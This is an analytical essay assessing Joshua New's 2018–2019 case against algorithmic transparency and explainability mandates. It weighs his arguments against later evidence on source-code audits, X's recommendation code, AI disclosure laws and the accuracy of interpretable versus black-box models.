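# Joshua New's case against algorithmic transparency and explainability mandates

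## Joshua New and the proposals he opposed

Joshua New is a technology policy analyst who argued, mostly in 2018 and 2019, against laws that would force companies to disclose their algorithms or make them explainable. He thought such laws would slow the use of artificial intelligence (AI) and do little to prevent the harms that worried their supporters. He wanted regulators to look at outcomes instead and hold the organisation that deploys an algorithm responsible for them.

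New made this case at the Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank that is part of the larger Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF). He was a policy analyst there in May 2018, when ITIF (2018) announced the Center's main report on the subject and named him as its lead author. By August he was a senior policy analyst. ITIF's profile page *Joshua New* lists degrees from American University in public communication and in a joint programme of communication, legal institutions, economics and government. He also worked on open government data, drug development and the opioid epidemic. The last item in ITIF's *Publications* list for him dates from November 2019.

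He then joined IBM. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's undated speaker page, *Joshua New*, lists him as a technology policy executive there and a senior fellow of the IBM Policy Lab, the company's forum for policy proposals. IBM's *Policy Lab Launches in Davos* names Ryan Hagemann as one of the lab's two directors. Hagemann had reached much the same view of transparency before New published his. In *Whither Algorithmic Accountability?*, Stapp (2018) noted that New's report resembled an op-ed that Hagemann and the lawyer Curt Levey had written for the Wall Street Journal a year earlier.

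ITIF, founded in 2006, is a nonprofit that calls itself nonpartisan. According to the Center for Data Innovation's *About the Center*, both organizations are funded by a range of corporations, charitable foundations and individuals. ITIF's *Our Supporters* lists donors who gave more than $10,000 in the past fiscal year, including Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Uber and Visa. The list is current, so it does not establish who funded the 2018 work, but several of these companies run the kind of system that a disclosure law would open to scrutiny. ITIF says it is editorially independent, and it openly holds that public policy "should almost always err on the side of spurring innovation". Readers have reason to check New's evidence with some care, though they cannot judge whether an argument is sound from its funding.

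### Transparency and explainability

Much of New's case depends on distinguishing transparency from explainability, terms that people in the debate often used interchangeably. *How Policymakers Can Foster Algorithmic Accountability* (New and Castro, 2018) defines transparency as disclosing an algorithm's code, its data or both, and explainability as making an algorithm interpretable to the people its decisions affect. The operator, the organisation that deploys the algorithm, could provide explainability by describing how the algorithm works or by choosing a system that can generate explanations of its decisions. New and Castro thought that many people who asked for transparency actually wanted explainability. Judith Donath of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, for instance, called for a "transparent process", but she meant text and graphics that would help patients, voters or loan applicants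 understand how a decision was made.

Suppose a bank's software rejects a woman's application for a car loan. Under a transparency rule, the bank would release the program that scored her, and perhaps the records used to train it. She could give the files to an expert, and a journalist could search them for signs of discrimination, but they would not include a plain explanation of why the bank refused her. Under an explainability rule, the bank would send her a letter giving a reason, such as that her debts are too large for her income or that she missed two payments last year. She could dispute a mistake, or pay down the debt and apply again. But she would not see the code, and she could not tell from her own letter whether the bank treats people like her worse than others.

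The Center for Data Innovation (2019) pointed out to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act already requires creditors to explain why they refused an applicant, whether or not an algorithm was involved.

The phrase "black box", common in this debate, blurs the same distinction. A bank's scoring system can be a black box because the bank keeps it secret, or because it is so complex that even its developers cannot follow how it gets from input to decision. Publishing the code would end the secrecy but might not make the system any easier to understand.

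### What others were proposing by 2018

The most sweeping demand came from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a Washington research and advocacy group founded in 1994. *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2014), submitted to the White House science office, endorsed a set of principles from a coalition of privacy groups, including that "the algorithms employed in big data should be made available to the public". New and Castro quote that line fairly, but the same principles also called for independent checks on data and algorithms and for remedies against unfair decisions. EPIC also wrote that transparency was "not sufficient" without oversight. It wanted companies to set out the factors behind each decision about a person, which New calls explainability.

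EPIC began an international campaign for algorithmic transparency in 2015. In a speech to UNESCO that year, its president, Marc Rotenberg, called knowledge of the algorithm "a fundamental human right", a statement EPIC (2017) later repeated to Congress. Its test case was Universal Tennis, a company that rated young athletes with a secret formula. EPIC (2018) asked the FTC to make that formula public, to prohibit unfair and deceptive algorithms, and to seek authority from Congress to require algorithmic transparency. It argued that secret algorithms conceal bias and deprive consumers of opportunities in the marketplace.

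Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician and former hedge fund analyst, argued in her 2016 book *Weapons of Math Destruction* that statistical models used to help decide which teachers to fire or which offenders get longer sentences can codify bias. She told the Los Angeles Times in 2016 that the most dangerous models combine scale, secrecy and the capacity to do harm. New and Castro quote her view that models with a significant impact on people's lives "should be open and available to the public". Her examples were credit scores and e-scores, the ratings that companies compile from people's online data. Among her other remedies, Scientific American's review of the book mentions a Hippocratic oath for data scientists and a discussion of how to regulate models.

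Frank Pasquale, a law professor, objected to corporate secrecy itself. In his 2015 book *The Black Box Society*, he argues that self-serving and reckless conduct in Silicon Valley and on Wall Street is common and "easy to hide in code protected by legal and real secrecy". According to a scholarly review of the book, he connects actual secrecy, legal secrecy and deliberate obfuscation, and uses "black box" to mean both the recorder that monitors an aircraft and a system whose workings nobody outside can see. People are closely monitored while dealing with institutions they cannot see into. Companies say that they keep their methods secret to protect intellectual property, but Pasquale also suspects "darker motives".

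The European Union had already passed the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which began to apply on 25 May 2018, four days after New's report came out. The GDPR gives people a right to "meaningful information" about some automated decisions. New and Castro read this as an explainability rule, though it is debatable how much the phrase requires an operator to reveal. They also cited France's secretary of state for digital affairs, Mounir Mahjoubi, who said that the government should not use an algorithm whose decisions it could not explain. Others wanted a new regulator. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a National Algorithm Safety Board, and the attorney Andrew Tutt proposed an agency modeled on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), with power to keep algorithms off the market until trials had shown them to be safe and effective.

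These demands differ considerably, and New's summary obscures the differences. He and Castro wrote that many in the transparency camp believe the source code of "any computer system that uses automated decisions" should be open to some degree of public scrutiny. That is close to EPIC's position, but it overstates O'Neil's, at least in the passages they quote, since she singled out models with a large effect on people's lives. It also has little to do with the European rule, which they themselves classify as concerning explanations.

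### His texts, from the 2018 report to the 2019 bill

The report, which New wrote for policymakers with the Center's director, Daniel Castro, appeared on 21 May 2018 and is the fullest statement of the case. It lists eight objections to transparency and explainability mandates, then discusses proposals for a single algorithm regulator and vague calls for ethical AI. It recommends what New and Castro call algorithmic accountability. Under this approach, operators would use various controls to verify that a system acts as they intend and to find and correct harmful outcomes. In ITIF's announcement, New warned that many rival proposals "would do little to protect consumers but would be sure to stall innovation".

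Two op-eds took the argument to a wider public that summer. The first, New's *How (and How Not) to Fix AI*, appeared on the technology site TechCrunch in late July. In it, he complained that the debate treated transparency and explainability "like silver bullets". According to ITIF's summary, he objected that both ideas regulate the inner workings of a company's algorithms when the law should hold the company accountable for outcomes.

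The second op-ed, *Why the U.S. Could Fall Behind in the Global AI Race*, appeared in Fortune on 1 August and framed the issue as one of national rivalry. New and Cianciolo (2018) warned that disclosure rules would help "bad actors" in China steal American source code. They also conceded that requiring explainability "can be appropriate" and is already the standard in fields such as criminal justice and consumer finance. New objected to extending the requirement to decisions that humans are not asked to explain.

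New and Castro then put the argument to the FTC, which was holding hearings on competition and consumer protection. On 20 August 2018 the Center for Data Innovation (2018) told the agency that the two most popular ideas for governing algorithms would do "more harm than good", and asked for light-touch regulation with tailored rules for particular sectors. EPIC asked for transparency legislation in the same proceeding that month. In a second filing, on 15 February 2019, New and Castro responded to a list of FTC questions, including what responsibility companies bear when these technologies injure consumers, whether existing law could deal with such injuries, and when a black box is acceptable. They answered that the law should require an explanation only where it already does so, and that any algorithm can be acceptable if its operator practises algorithmic accountability.

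Two months later, in April 2019, Senators Cory Booker and Ron Wyden and Representative Yvette Clarke introduced the Algorithmic Accountability Act. It would have had the FTC write rules requiring large firms to conduct impact assessments, which are documented studies of a system's risks, for "high-risk" automated decision systems. In *How to Fix the Algorithmic Accountability Act*, New (2019) criticized the bill chiefly for covering automated decisions but not equally risky human ones. The bill let companies keep their assessments private, but New thought it would be better to publish them, with proprietary details removed, so that consumers and groups such as Consumer Reports could compare the risks. His opposition to disclosure evidently applied to code and data, but not to every kind of public information about an algorithm.

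The second FTC filing reproduces long passages of the report almost word for word, and the op-eds condense it, so the six texts from these sixteen months are not a growing body of evidence. Most of the claims are best tested by examining the report.

### Innovation and precaution

New and Castro frame the dispute as a choice between two principles. They define the precautionary principle as the view that innovations "must be proven safe before they are deployed". Under the innovation principle, most innovations bring society overwhelming benefits, so government should remove obstacles to them and add safeguards where public safety needs them. They credit the innovation principle with America's success on the internet. Their examples are the law that bars taxes on internet access, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which shields internet companies from liability for what their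 users do, and the absence of a general data protection law like Europe's. Amazon, eBay, Google and Facebook all grew under these policies, but that doesn't show how much of their growth came from the policies and how much from, for instance, venture capital or the size of the American market.

New and Castro wrote that most of the proposals endorse the precautionary principle, a description that fits Tutt's FDA for algorithms better than it fits disclosure rules. Tutt's proposal is precautionary in the sense they define, because nobody could sell an algorithm before trials had cleared it. But a bank that must publish its scoring model, or give each rejected applicant a reason, can start lending with the model on the first day without having proved anything about its safety. To count explainability rules as precautionary, New and Castro need the further premise that the most accurate systems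 are often ones nobody can explain, so that requiring explanations effectively bans them. They do assert this, and their case against explainability relies on it far more than on any general principle about innovation.

New opposed blanket mandates, legal requirements that apply across many uses of algorithms whatever the risk. He accepted transparency and explainability as tools within particular sectors. For example, courts that use a fairly simple risk score in sentencing could inspect its variables and their weights, and a business without the expertise to check its software could show the code to an outside auditor under a confidentiality agreement. In a section of the report headed "Doing nothing is not the answer", he and Castro disagreed with Mouloud Dey of the software company SAS France, who thought that industry could regulate itself.

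Their reason was that market pressure fails in some cases. A government agency may lose little when its algorithm makes bad decisions about other people. A self-driving car can do so much damage that regulation may be warranted even though its maker has a strong incentive to avoid accidents. An online jobs board that targets advertisements by postcode might steer good openings towards applicants of one race, even if it never uses race as a variable. It might do this without obviously breaking any law, and it would have little financial incentive to find out.

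## Would publishing source code reveal harm?

New and Castro argued that making companies publish their code would do little good and some damage, because outsiders would not understand it, rivals would copy it, cheats would exploit it, and publication would not cure filter bubbles or disinformation. These objections are strongest against demands like EPIC's, for code that anyone can inspect, and much weaker against the other kinds of disclosure that legislators have mostly chosen.

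### Can outsiders read the code?

New and Castro doubt that even well-funded regulators or advocacy groups could reliably learn much from the code and data of an advanced AI system. Their first example is the discussion site Reddit, which had published part of its formula for ranking posts. They quote researchers led by Christian Sandvig of the University of Michigan, who wrote that expert programmers were "sharply and publicly divided" about what that part did.

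The dispute was narrower than the quotation suggests. According to Business Insider's *Two Programmers Claim Reddit's Voting Algorithm Is Flawed*, the formula combined a post's age with its net votes. Ian Greenleaf, a programmer, noticed that once a new post's net vote fell below zero, the formula ranked it beneath posts a year old, so two early downvotes could bury it. A librarian, Jonathan Rochkind, blamed a typo in the code. Someone who appeared to be a Reddit administrator replied that this made no practical difference, because posts with negative scores never reached the front page and the page for new posts sorted them by date. Both sides seem to have understood what the formula computed, but they disagreed about whether the low ranking mattered on the live site, which no one could determine from the formula alone.

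Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014), in *Auditing Algorithms*, concluded that investigators would learn little from reading code. A discriminatory program is unlikely to contain a line that mentions race, and it may do harm only when it runs on particular data. But they were comparing methods of investigation, and they called for "regulation toward auditability". They preferred recruiting many users to run tests on a platform and collect what it showed them. They also wanted exceptions for public-interest audits in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the US anti-hacking law, and funding for routine audits by outsiders. New and Castro quote the doubts about code but leave out the call for auditability. Chan, Choi and colleagues, in *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media*, have since audited one of Reddit's own feeds from outside the company.

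New and Castro's other example, Deep Patient, is a harder case. Researchers at Mount Sinai in New York built it to predict disease from medical records. In *Deep Patient*, Miotto, Li and colleagues (2016) describe training a neural network on the records of about 700,000 patients by blanking out entries at random and adjusting the network until it could fill them in. The network reduced 41,072 possible items in each record, such as diagnoses, drugs and lab tests, to 500 numbers. Other programs used those numbers to estimate a patient's risk of each of 78 diseases. Someone who read the code would learn this procedure, but not which signs of schizophrenia the network had picked up. The project's leader, Joel Dudley, did not know either, according to an article by Will Knight discussed in Big Medium's *The Dark Secret at the Heart of AI*.

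New and Castro are right about Deep Patient. Their point doesn't depend on a system having "thousands of layers" of simulated neurons, since this one had three. But its developers could still test it. They set aside 76,214 patients, compared the system's predictions with the new diagnoses these patients received over the following year, and published the results. A hospital considering Deep Patient would learn more from tests like these than from the code, as would a regulator who suspected that it worked badly for some groups.

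X, formerly Twitter, later provided a much larger test of what outsiders can learn from code when it published much of its recommendation software in 2023 and a major update in September 2025. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) started from the posts that a user sees and traced each decision back through about 615,000 lines of code. At 13 points they could go no further because X had left something out, such as the ranking models or the definition of "spam". The release listed 30 weights for different reactions to a post, but all were set to zero because X supplies the real values elsewhere. It also contained old code that no longer ran, which could easily have misled a less careful reader.

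Bekavac and Mayer still found that in 2023 X multiplied the scores of posts from holders of its paid blue checkmark by four for their followers and by two for everyone else. The 2025 software can label posts as left, right or neutral and count how many of each it shows a particular user. According to a comment in the code, the label does not affect recommendations. The counting is off by default, and Bekavac and Mayer could not tell from the release whether X had switched it on.

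They used Anthropic's Claude models to help trace references through the files. New and Castro were writing in 2018, without such tools, and their doubt that outsiders could examine code at scale now seems less justified. However, X has moved more of its decisions into its large language model, Grok, and the release does not include Grok's instructions or weights, so New and Castro's doubt about the models themselves seems more justified.

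### Would competitors copy it?

New and Castro argue that if a company has to publish its software, competitors can copy it without paying to develop it, so the company has less reason to invest. They accept that copyright would give some protection in the United States, but not in countries that routinely ignore it. In their op-ed, New and Cianciolo warn about China in the same passage where they claim that AI systems are too complex for outsiders to scrutinise.

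The two claims can both be true, since a rival can run a program without understanding it. But how much a rival gains depends on how much the company publishes. X released a rewritten version of its software in January 2026, and researchers told Engadget that it lacked both the trained model and the training data (*X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say*, 2026). Neither a competitor nor an auditor could do much with that release. Including the model would have made it far more useful to both. So public disclosure does have the drawback that New describes, which tends to grow as the disclosure becomes more informative.

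Confidential disclosure avoids most of this problem. According to Sandvig and colleagues, Pasquale proposed in 2010 that companies give their algorithms to expert third parties, who would examine them without making them public. New and Castro nonetheless accuse him of dismissing intellectual property "out of hand". Secrecy also causes harm. The Knight Institute's *Transparency’s AI Problem* describes companies that sold algorithms to government agencies and then invoked trade secrecy against people challenging the decisions in court.

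Secrecy also gives less protection than New implies. Burtell and Mahmood (2026) note in *AI Transparency*, a brief from the America First Policy Institute, that OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained on ChatGPT's outputs. DeepSeek would not have needed source code to do that. Burtell and Mahmood are at least as worried about China as New was, yet they support mandatory disclosure of safety plans and test results, rather than code.

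### Would people game it?

New and Castro's main example of gaming contains a mistake. They write that Google for years ordered its search results with PageRank, "based on factors such as a website's meta tags and keywords", and that site owners exploited this by filling pages with hidden text. PageRank uses neither meta tags nor keywords, but scores pages by their links, as Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, explained in a 1998 paper. Each page divides its score among the pages it links to, so a page scores higher when many pages link to it, especially if those pages have high scores themselves. Google also matched the words on a page, so hidden keywords may have affected its results, but not through PageRank.

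The argument still holds after the correction, because people can manipulate links too. Site owners who knew that links counted bought them or set up networks of sites that linked to one another. But PageRank's inventors had published the method, and Google still became the dominant search engine, adding other signals over time. Its success is also some evidence against the fear of copying, though a patent protected PageRank and would not protect a trade secret.

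Sandvig and colleagues took seriously the risk that people would use published code to game a system. They note that even Reddit kept one part of its system secret, the "vote fuzzing" code, to stop spambots from exploiting it. But people with money at stake can also find out a lot by trial and error, without seeing the code. Sandvig and colleagues describe the "reply girls" of 2012, who had no access to YouTube's code but discovered that they could attract viewers by marking their videos as responses to popular ones about the news.

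After X released source code in January 2026, users began posting advice on how to reach more people, and one such post had more than 350,000 views. The computer scientist John Thickstun told Engadget that these users "can't possibly draw those conclusions" from what X had published. X had withheld its ranking weights "for security reasons", but Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, note that it published them in August.

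How much gaming matters depends on the system. A spam filter is of little use once spammers know exactly how to pass it. But if a borrower learns that missed payments lower her score and games the bank's model by starting to pay on time, the bank should welcome it.

### Filter bubbles and disinformation

The German chancellor Angela Merkel argued that algorithms can distort people's perception when they are not transparent, and her justice minister, Katarina Barley, blamed them for helping disinformation spread. Both thought transparency would let users see how platforms were influencing them. New and Castro expected transparency to make disinformation worse, because bad actors would use the disclosed information to flood platforms with misleading content. They offered no separate evidence for this prediction, which follows from the gaming argument and is only as strong as that argument is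 for a given platform.

They are surely right that few people would escape a filter bubble by downloading some code. Researchers, however, can use the code to find out which part of a system favours bad content. Li and Gao rebuilt X's 2023 algorithm and simulated how it would spread posts about the 2024 US election. X gave each post a score

$$S = \sum_k w_k p_k,$$

where $p_k$ is the predicted probability that a user will react in a certain way, such as with a like or a reply, and $w_k$ is the weight that X gives to that reaction. Because the formula simply adds these up, enough likes and retweets can make up for a lack of replies. This helped posts that linked to unreliable sources. Among posts with the same total engagement, replies made up 33.0% of the engagement with these posts, against 46.4% for posts that linked to reliable ones.

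Changing the weights did little to reduce the advantage, and sometimes increased it. In the simulation, holding back a post until the system expected it to draw enough replies and quotations did reduce the advantage, without lowering overall engagement. New and Castro could fairly object that X does not have to adopt the idea, and that a simulation may not match the live platform.

In *Personalized Rankings and User Engagement*, Moehring (2023) used Reddit's public code, which was New and Castro's own example of code that experts could not agree on. He reconstructed the scores that order posts in Reddit's largest politics community and compared posts with nearly equal scores. Moving from second place to first raised the number of comments a post received in a period by 43.6%. He then estimated that a personalised feed built to maximise engagement would lead people to engage with a politically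 narrower range of publishers. Also ranking for credibility could raise highly credible publishers' share of the average user's engagement by 6.8 percentage points, while reducing engagement by 2.0%. Both studies needed data on posts and reactions as well as code, much as Sandvig and colleagues would have predicted.

### What else a company can disclose

Source code is only one thing a company can disclose, and often not the most useful. New and Castro themselves mention some milder proposals. Ben Wagner of the Centre for Internet and Human Rights wanted companies to disclose whether an algorithm or a person had made a decision. The market research executive Barry Chudakov suggested something like a nutrition label for algorithms. O'Neil wanted the operators of some potentially harmful models to disclose the models' input data and targeting results.

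The United States has also required disclosure of an algorithm before. American Airlines owned SABRE, a reservation system that listed American's flights ahead of better ones from other airlines, and American's president told Congress that the company had built it to do this. Sandvig and colleagues recount that in 1984 regulators required operators of such systems to tell anyone who asked what criteria they used to order flights and how they weighted each one.

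New's first three objections apply very unevenly to these alternatives:

| What the company discloses | Can outsiders understand it? | Can rivals copy it? | Can people game it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source code, to everyone | In part, but not a trained model | Yes | Yes, especially in search, spam filtering and moderation |
| That it uses an algorithm, and why | Yes | No | Hardly |
| The main criteria and their weights | Yes, if the system is fairly simple | In part | Yes |
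| Training data | Experts can, with effort | Yes, but much less from a summary | Sometimes |
| Test results and error rates | Yes, if it explains the tests | No | Only if they expose a weakness |
| Code, model and data, to auditors in confidence | Experts can run their own tests | Only after a leak | Only after a leak |

None of these would eliminate filter bubbles by itself, though testing what different users see would at least show how severe they are. Each also has drawbacks that New did not discuss. Mount Sinai could hardly publish its patients' records. A company that reports its own test results can choose flattering tests. Confidential audits leave the public dependent on experts. The Knight Institute essay objects to that kind of oversight for government uses of AI because it gives the people affected no say.

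Sometimes an ordinary document reveals more about harm than source code would. Burtell and Mahmood cite Meta's 200-page internal rules, leaked to Reuters in 2025, which allowed its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta removed those passages after journalists asked about them.

Some companies have accepted much of this. In 2020 IBM's Policy Lab published a paper by its directors, Ryan Hagemann and Jean-Marc Leclerc, who wrote that requiring disclosure "should be the default expectation" for many companies that create, distribute or sell AI systems. They wanted companies to disclose a system's purpose, but expressly excluded source code and trade secrets. Low-risk systems might not need this disclosure. For systems with significant effects on people, they also wanted explanations, records of the training data, and documents that consumers could understand,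 with information such as error analysis. In 2018 New and Castro had quoted Hagemann and Levey's warning that transparency "sounds nice" but may be harmful. Hagemann's later position is compatible with that warning on source code, but it shows that a critic of publishing code could support a good deal of other disclosure.

### What legislators chose

Two recent laws take a similar route, requiring AI developers to disclose how they manage risks but not to publish source code. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of the most powerful AI models and places its main duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days.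 They may remove trade secrets from what they publish, but must describe the kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties, allows 72 hours to report an incident, and also lets companies protect trade secrets.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers to give different information to different audiences. The developer of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of its training content, tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do, and keep technical documentation for regulators. For high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, the documentation must also cover the system's design, data and accuracy. Regulators may demand source code only if documents and tests have not been enough, and they must keep it confidential. The EU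 has postponed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest.

These laws are close to what New wanted on source code, but they require disclosure from developers whatever sector their models are used in, and he preferred rules for particular sectors. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) had argued for such disclosure in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Governor Gavin Newsom requested. They found "systemic opacity in key areas" of the industry and recommended that companies publish information about their data, safety practices and testing. They also recommended outside evaluation and whistleblower protections, so that the public would not have to rely on the companies' own claims. They based these recommendations partly on the history of regulating consumer products and energy.

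It is too early to know whether SB 53 has prevented any harm. The EU's Digital Services Act has been tested a little more. It requires large platforms to describe the main parameters of their recommendation systems in plain language and to give approved researchers access to non-public data. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for breaching its duty to give researchers access to data. Bekavac and Mayer list what researchers should now request from X under the Act, including the instructions it gives Grok and figures on how accurately Grok labels posts. X chose what to put in its voluntary release, and outsiders cannot judge whether trade secrecy or security justified what it left out.

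## Does requiring explanations make AI less accurate?

New's main argument against explainability mandates was that they would leave people with worse AI. New and Castro reasoned that more complex algorithms are harder to explain but usually more accurate. A law requiring explanations would therefore push companies towards simpler, less accurate systems. Where companies could not accept any loss of accuracy, it would effectively ban the best systems.

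Their example is the self-driving car, which has to tell a pedestrian from a picture of a person on a billboard. They thought that even a slight loss of accuracy could be "enormously dangerous". They acknowledged that research into explainable AI might eventually remove the trade-off. Until then, they argued, a mandate would make sense only where it was worth giving up accuracy, "and these cases are rare".

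By February 2019, New and Castro sounded less hopeful about the research. In the Center for Data Innovation's FTC filing (2019), they wrote that it was unclear whether the trade-off would ever disappear entirely. Asked when a black box is acceptable, they replied that opacity is a disadvantage only if the particular decision calls for an explanation, because the complexity that makes a system opaque also lets it solve hard problems better than people can. They cited a Center survey in which only 25% of US internet users agreed that a medical app's ability to explain a diagnosis mattered more than the diagnosis being correct. But the question made people rank the two, so the result doesn't show how many wanted both.

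New and Castro begin by saying that there "can be inescapable trade-offs", but conclude that a mandate "is essentially a mandate to use less-effective AI". That conclusion follows only if the trade-off is nearly universal and companies can explain only simple models. But their definition of explainability includes an operator's description of how its algorithm works, which the operator can write without changing the algorithm.

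### Do complex models predict better?

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, is the best-known critic of the trade-off. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. She is mainly concerned with structured data, meaning tables with meaningful columns such as age or income. She argues that an interpretable model, one simple enough for a person to follow directly, often does about as well as a black box on such data. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. Her team gained much more by using the results to find and correct errors in the data, which is easier with a model that people can follow.

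Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, compared it with a formula that uses only a defendant's age and number of previous convictions. The formula, a logistic regression, estimates the probability of reoffending as

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a + b \cdot \text{age} + c \cdot \text{convictions})}},$$

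where a computer chooses $a$, $b$ and $c$ to fit past cases. Anyone can see from $b$ and $c$ how much each fact counts. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?*, COMPAS was right 65.4% of the time, a version of the formula with seven facts was right 66.6% of the time, and the version with two did almost exactly as well as COMPAS.

Rudin points to an even simpler model that was as accurate as COMPAS. It predicts an arrest within two years if the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, or is 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. Otherwise it predicts no arrest. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017) describes the method that found these rules by searching for the best short list of if-then statements.

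COMPAS may not be a very complex model, so this comparison may not refute New. Dressel and Farid described it as using 137 features. The company that sells it, equivant, replied in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that most of these describe a defendant's needs and are not used in the risk score. Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues, who say they have no ties to the company, also write in *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid* that relatively few of the changeable factors COMPAS records, such as employment and family relationships, contribute to the score. If so, COMPAS is a black box mostly because its owner keeps it secret. The comparison is then a good reason for courts not to pay for a secret formula, but it is little evidence about whether complex models are more accurate than simple ones.

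In other research on predicting reoffending, Wang, Han and colleagues, including Rudin, found no clear benefit from using black boxes in earlier studies (*In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning*, 2020). Garrett and Rudin suggest in *The Right to a Glass Box* (2024) that this may be because whether someone is arrested within two years depends heavily on chance and on circumstances that no database records. Since no model can predict the random part, many different models will reach about the same accuracy, and at least one of them is likely to be simple.

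Recent tests on a wider range of structured data support New more. *TabArena* (2025) is a benchmark of 51 datasets that rates methods by Elo, the system used to rank chess players. Its interpretable model, the Explainable Boosting Machine, adds up a separate contribution from each variable, so a person can see how each one affected the result. At its best setting it scored 1292, against 1532 for LightGBM, which combines many decision trees, and 1569 for the best neural network. A gap of 240 points implies that LightGBM would win about 80% of their comparisons. But Elo ignores the size of each win, and the margins were smaller than that rate suggests. On average, the best method for each dataset had an error 14.4% lower than the interpretable model's and 8.3% lower than LightGBM's.

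The accuracy lost by using an interpretable model also varies widely from one dataset to another. *XNNTab* (2025) compares several models on seven datasets, using a score from 0 to 1 that rewards a model for doing well on every category. On one dataset, logistic regression scored 0.701 and XGBoost, another combination of trees, scored 0.716. On another, the scores were 0.476 and 0.942. XNNTab, a neural network built to be interpretable, scored within 0.02 of XGBoost on six of the seven datasets. However, these results come from XNNTab's own developers, and the model is presumably much harder to follow than three rules about age and prior offences.

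Since then the best black boxes have improved. *TabFM* (2026) presents a large neural network that can make predictions from a new table without further training. In tests on TabArena's 51 datasets, it won most of its comparisons with every rival, including tuned tree models. By November another such network, Kumo-Tabular, was winning about 95% of its comparisons in the ranking of 99 methods in *TabAbax* (2026). Interpretable models that trailed tree models in 2025 are probably further behind the leaders now.

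Rudin could fairly reply that a benchmark uses fixed data, so it leaves out the cleaning and rethinking that interpretable models make easier. But her claim that the difference in accuracy is usually insignificant looks weaker than it did in 2018. A bank or court would have to compare the models on its own records to know how much accuracy it would lose by using an interpretable one. For predicting reoffending, the loss seems to be very small.

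New's first step is much stronger for images and language. Garrett and Rudin themselves say that neural networks are currently the best technique for images, sound and large bodies of text. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) similarly says that deep networks generally perform best where data is plentiful, while simpler additive models remain competitive on tabular data, particularly small datasets.

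Garrett and Rudin have a counterexample from 2019, a neural network that identified birds as accurately as black-box models did. It compared parts of a photograph with parts of the photographs it had trained on, so it could show a user that it had recognised a red-bellied woodpecker by its bright red cap. That is useful, but the user still can't follow how the network matched that cap to the ones in its training photographs. Garrett and Rudin also list diabetes prediction and online marketing as fields where interpretable models have been as accurate as black-box models, but they don't list language.

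New's self-driving car is thus an example of the kind of problem where his argument works best. But most of the explainability rules he opposed concern decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, and many of the systems that make those decisions use tabular data.

### Can a company explain a black box afterwards?

A company that wants to keep a complex black-box model can use post hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after the model has made a decision. If these explanations were reliable, New's trade-off would largely disappear, because the company could keep the model and still explain its decisions.

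Rudin argues that explanations of a model cannot be fully reliable, because an explanation that matched the model in every case could replace it. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and the person who receives it cannot tell whether it is wrong in her case. Even an explanation that predicts the model's decisions well may give the wrong reasons for them. The news organisation ProPublica fitted its own formula to COMPAS scores, included race as a variable, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS uses only things like age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. If so, ProPublica's formula could reproduce many of the scores while including a factor that COMPAS does not use.

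Such a mistake could lead the woman whose bank refused her a car loan to spend a year fixing the wrong problem. The letter might cite her missed payments when the model had marked her down for something else. Garrett and Rudin add that different explanation methods regularly give conflicting explanations, and that they tend to go wrong on close decisions, where people most need them to be right.

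This criticism gives New some support that he did not use. If post hoc explanations are too inaccurate to count as explanations, a strict mandate would exclude black boxes. Rudin welcomes that result for high-stakes decisions because she thinks society would lose little accuracy.

However, an explanation can leave a lot out and still be good enough for a regulator. *Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) models a regulator who oversees a lender but cannot take in the lender's whole algorithm. The regulator can either allow only simple models or allow complex ones and judge them by a simple description. Let $f_R$ be the scoring rule the regulator prefers and $f_L$ the one the lender prefers. The paper shows that allowing only simple models can be best only when $f_R$ is easier to describe in simple terms than the difference $f_L - f_R$. This usually means that the regulator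 and lender want very different things, or that a simple model predicts almost as well anyway.

They then tested the idea on credit records, training a complex model on more than 200,000 borrowers and over 500 features. They assumed that the regulator wanted to reduce the gap in approval rates between minority and other applicants, but could see only a summary of the model based on a few variables. A standard summary used the variables that best described the model's average behaviour, while a targeted one used those most closely related to differences between the groups.

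| What the regulator requires | Gap in approval rates | Accuracy of predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.5 percentage points | Good |
| A very simple model | About 3.5 points | Considerably worse |
| A complex model with a standard explanation | 0.9 points | Good |
| A complex model with a targeted explanation | Close to zero | Good |

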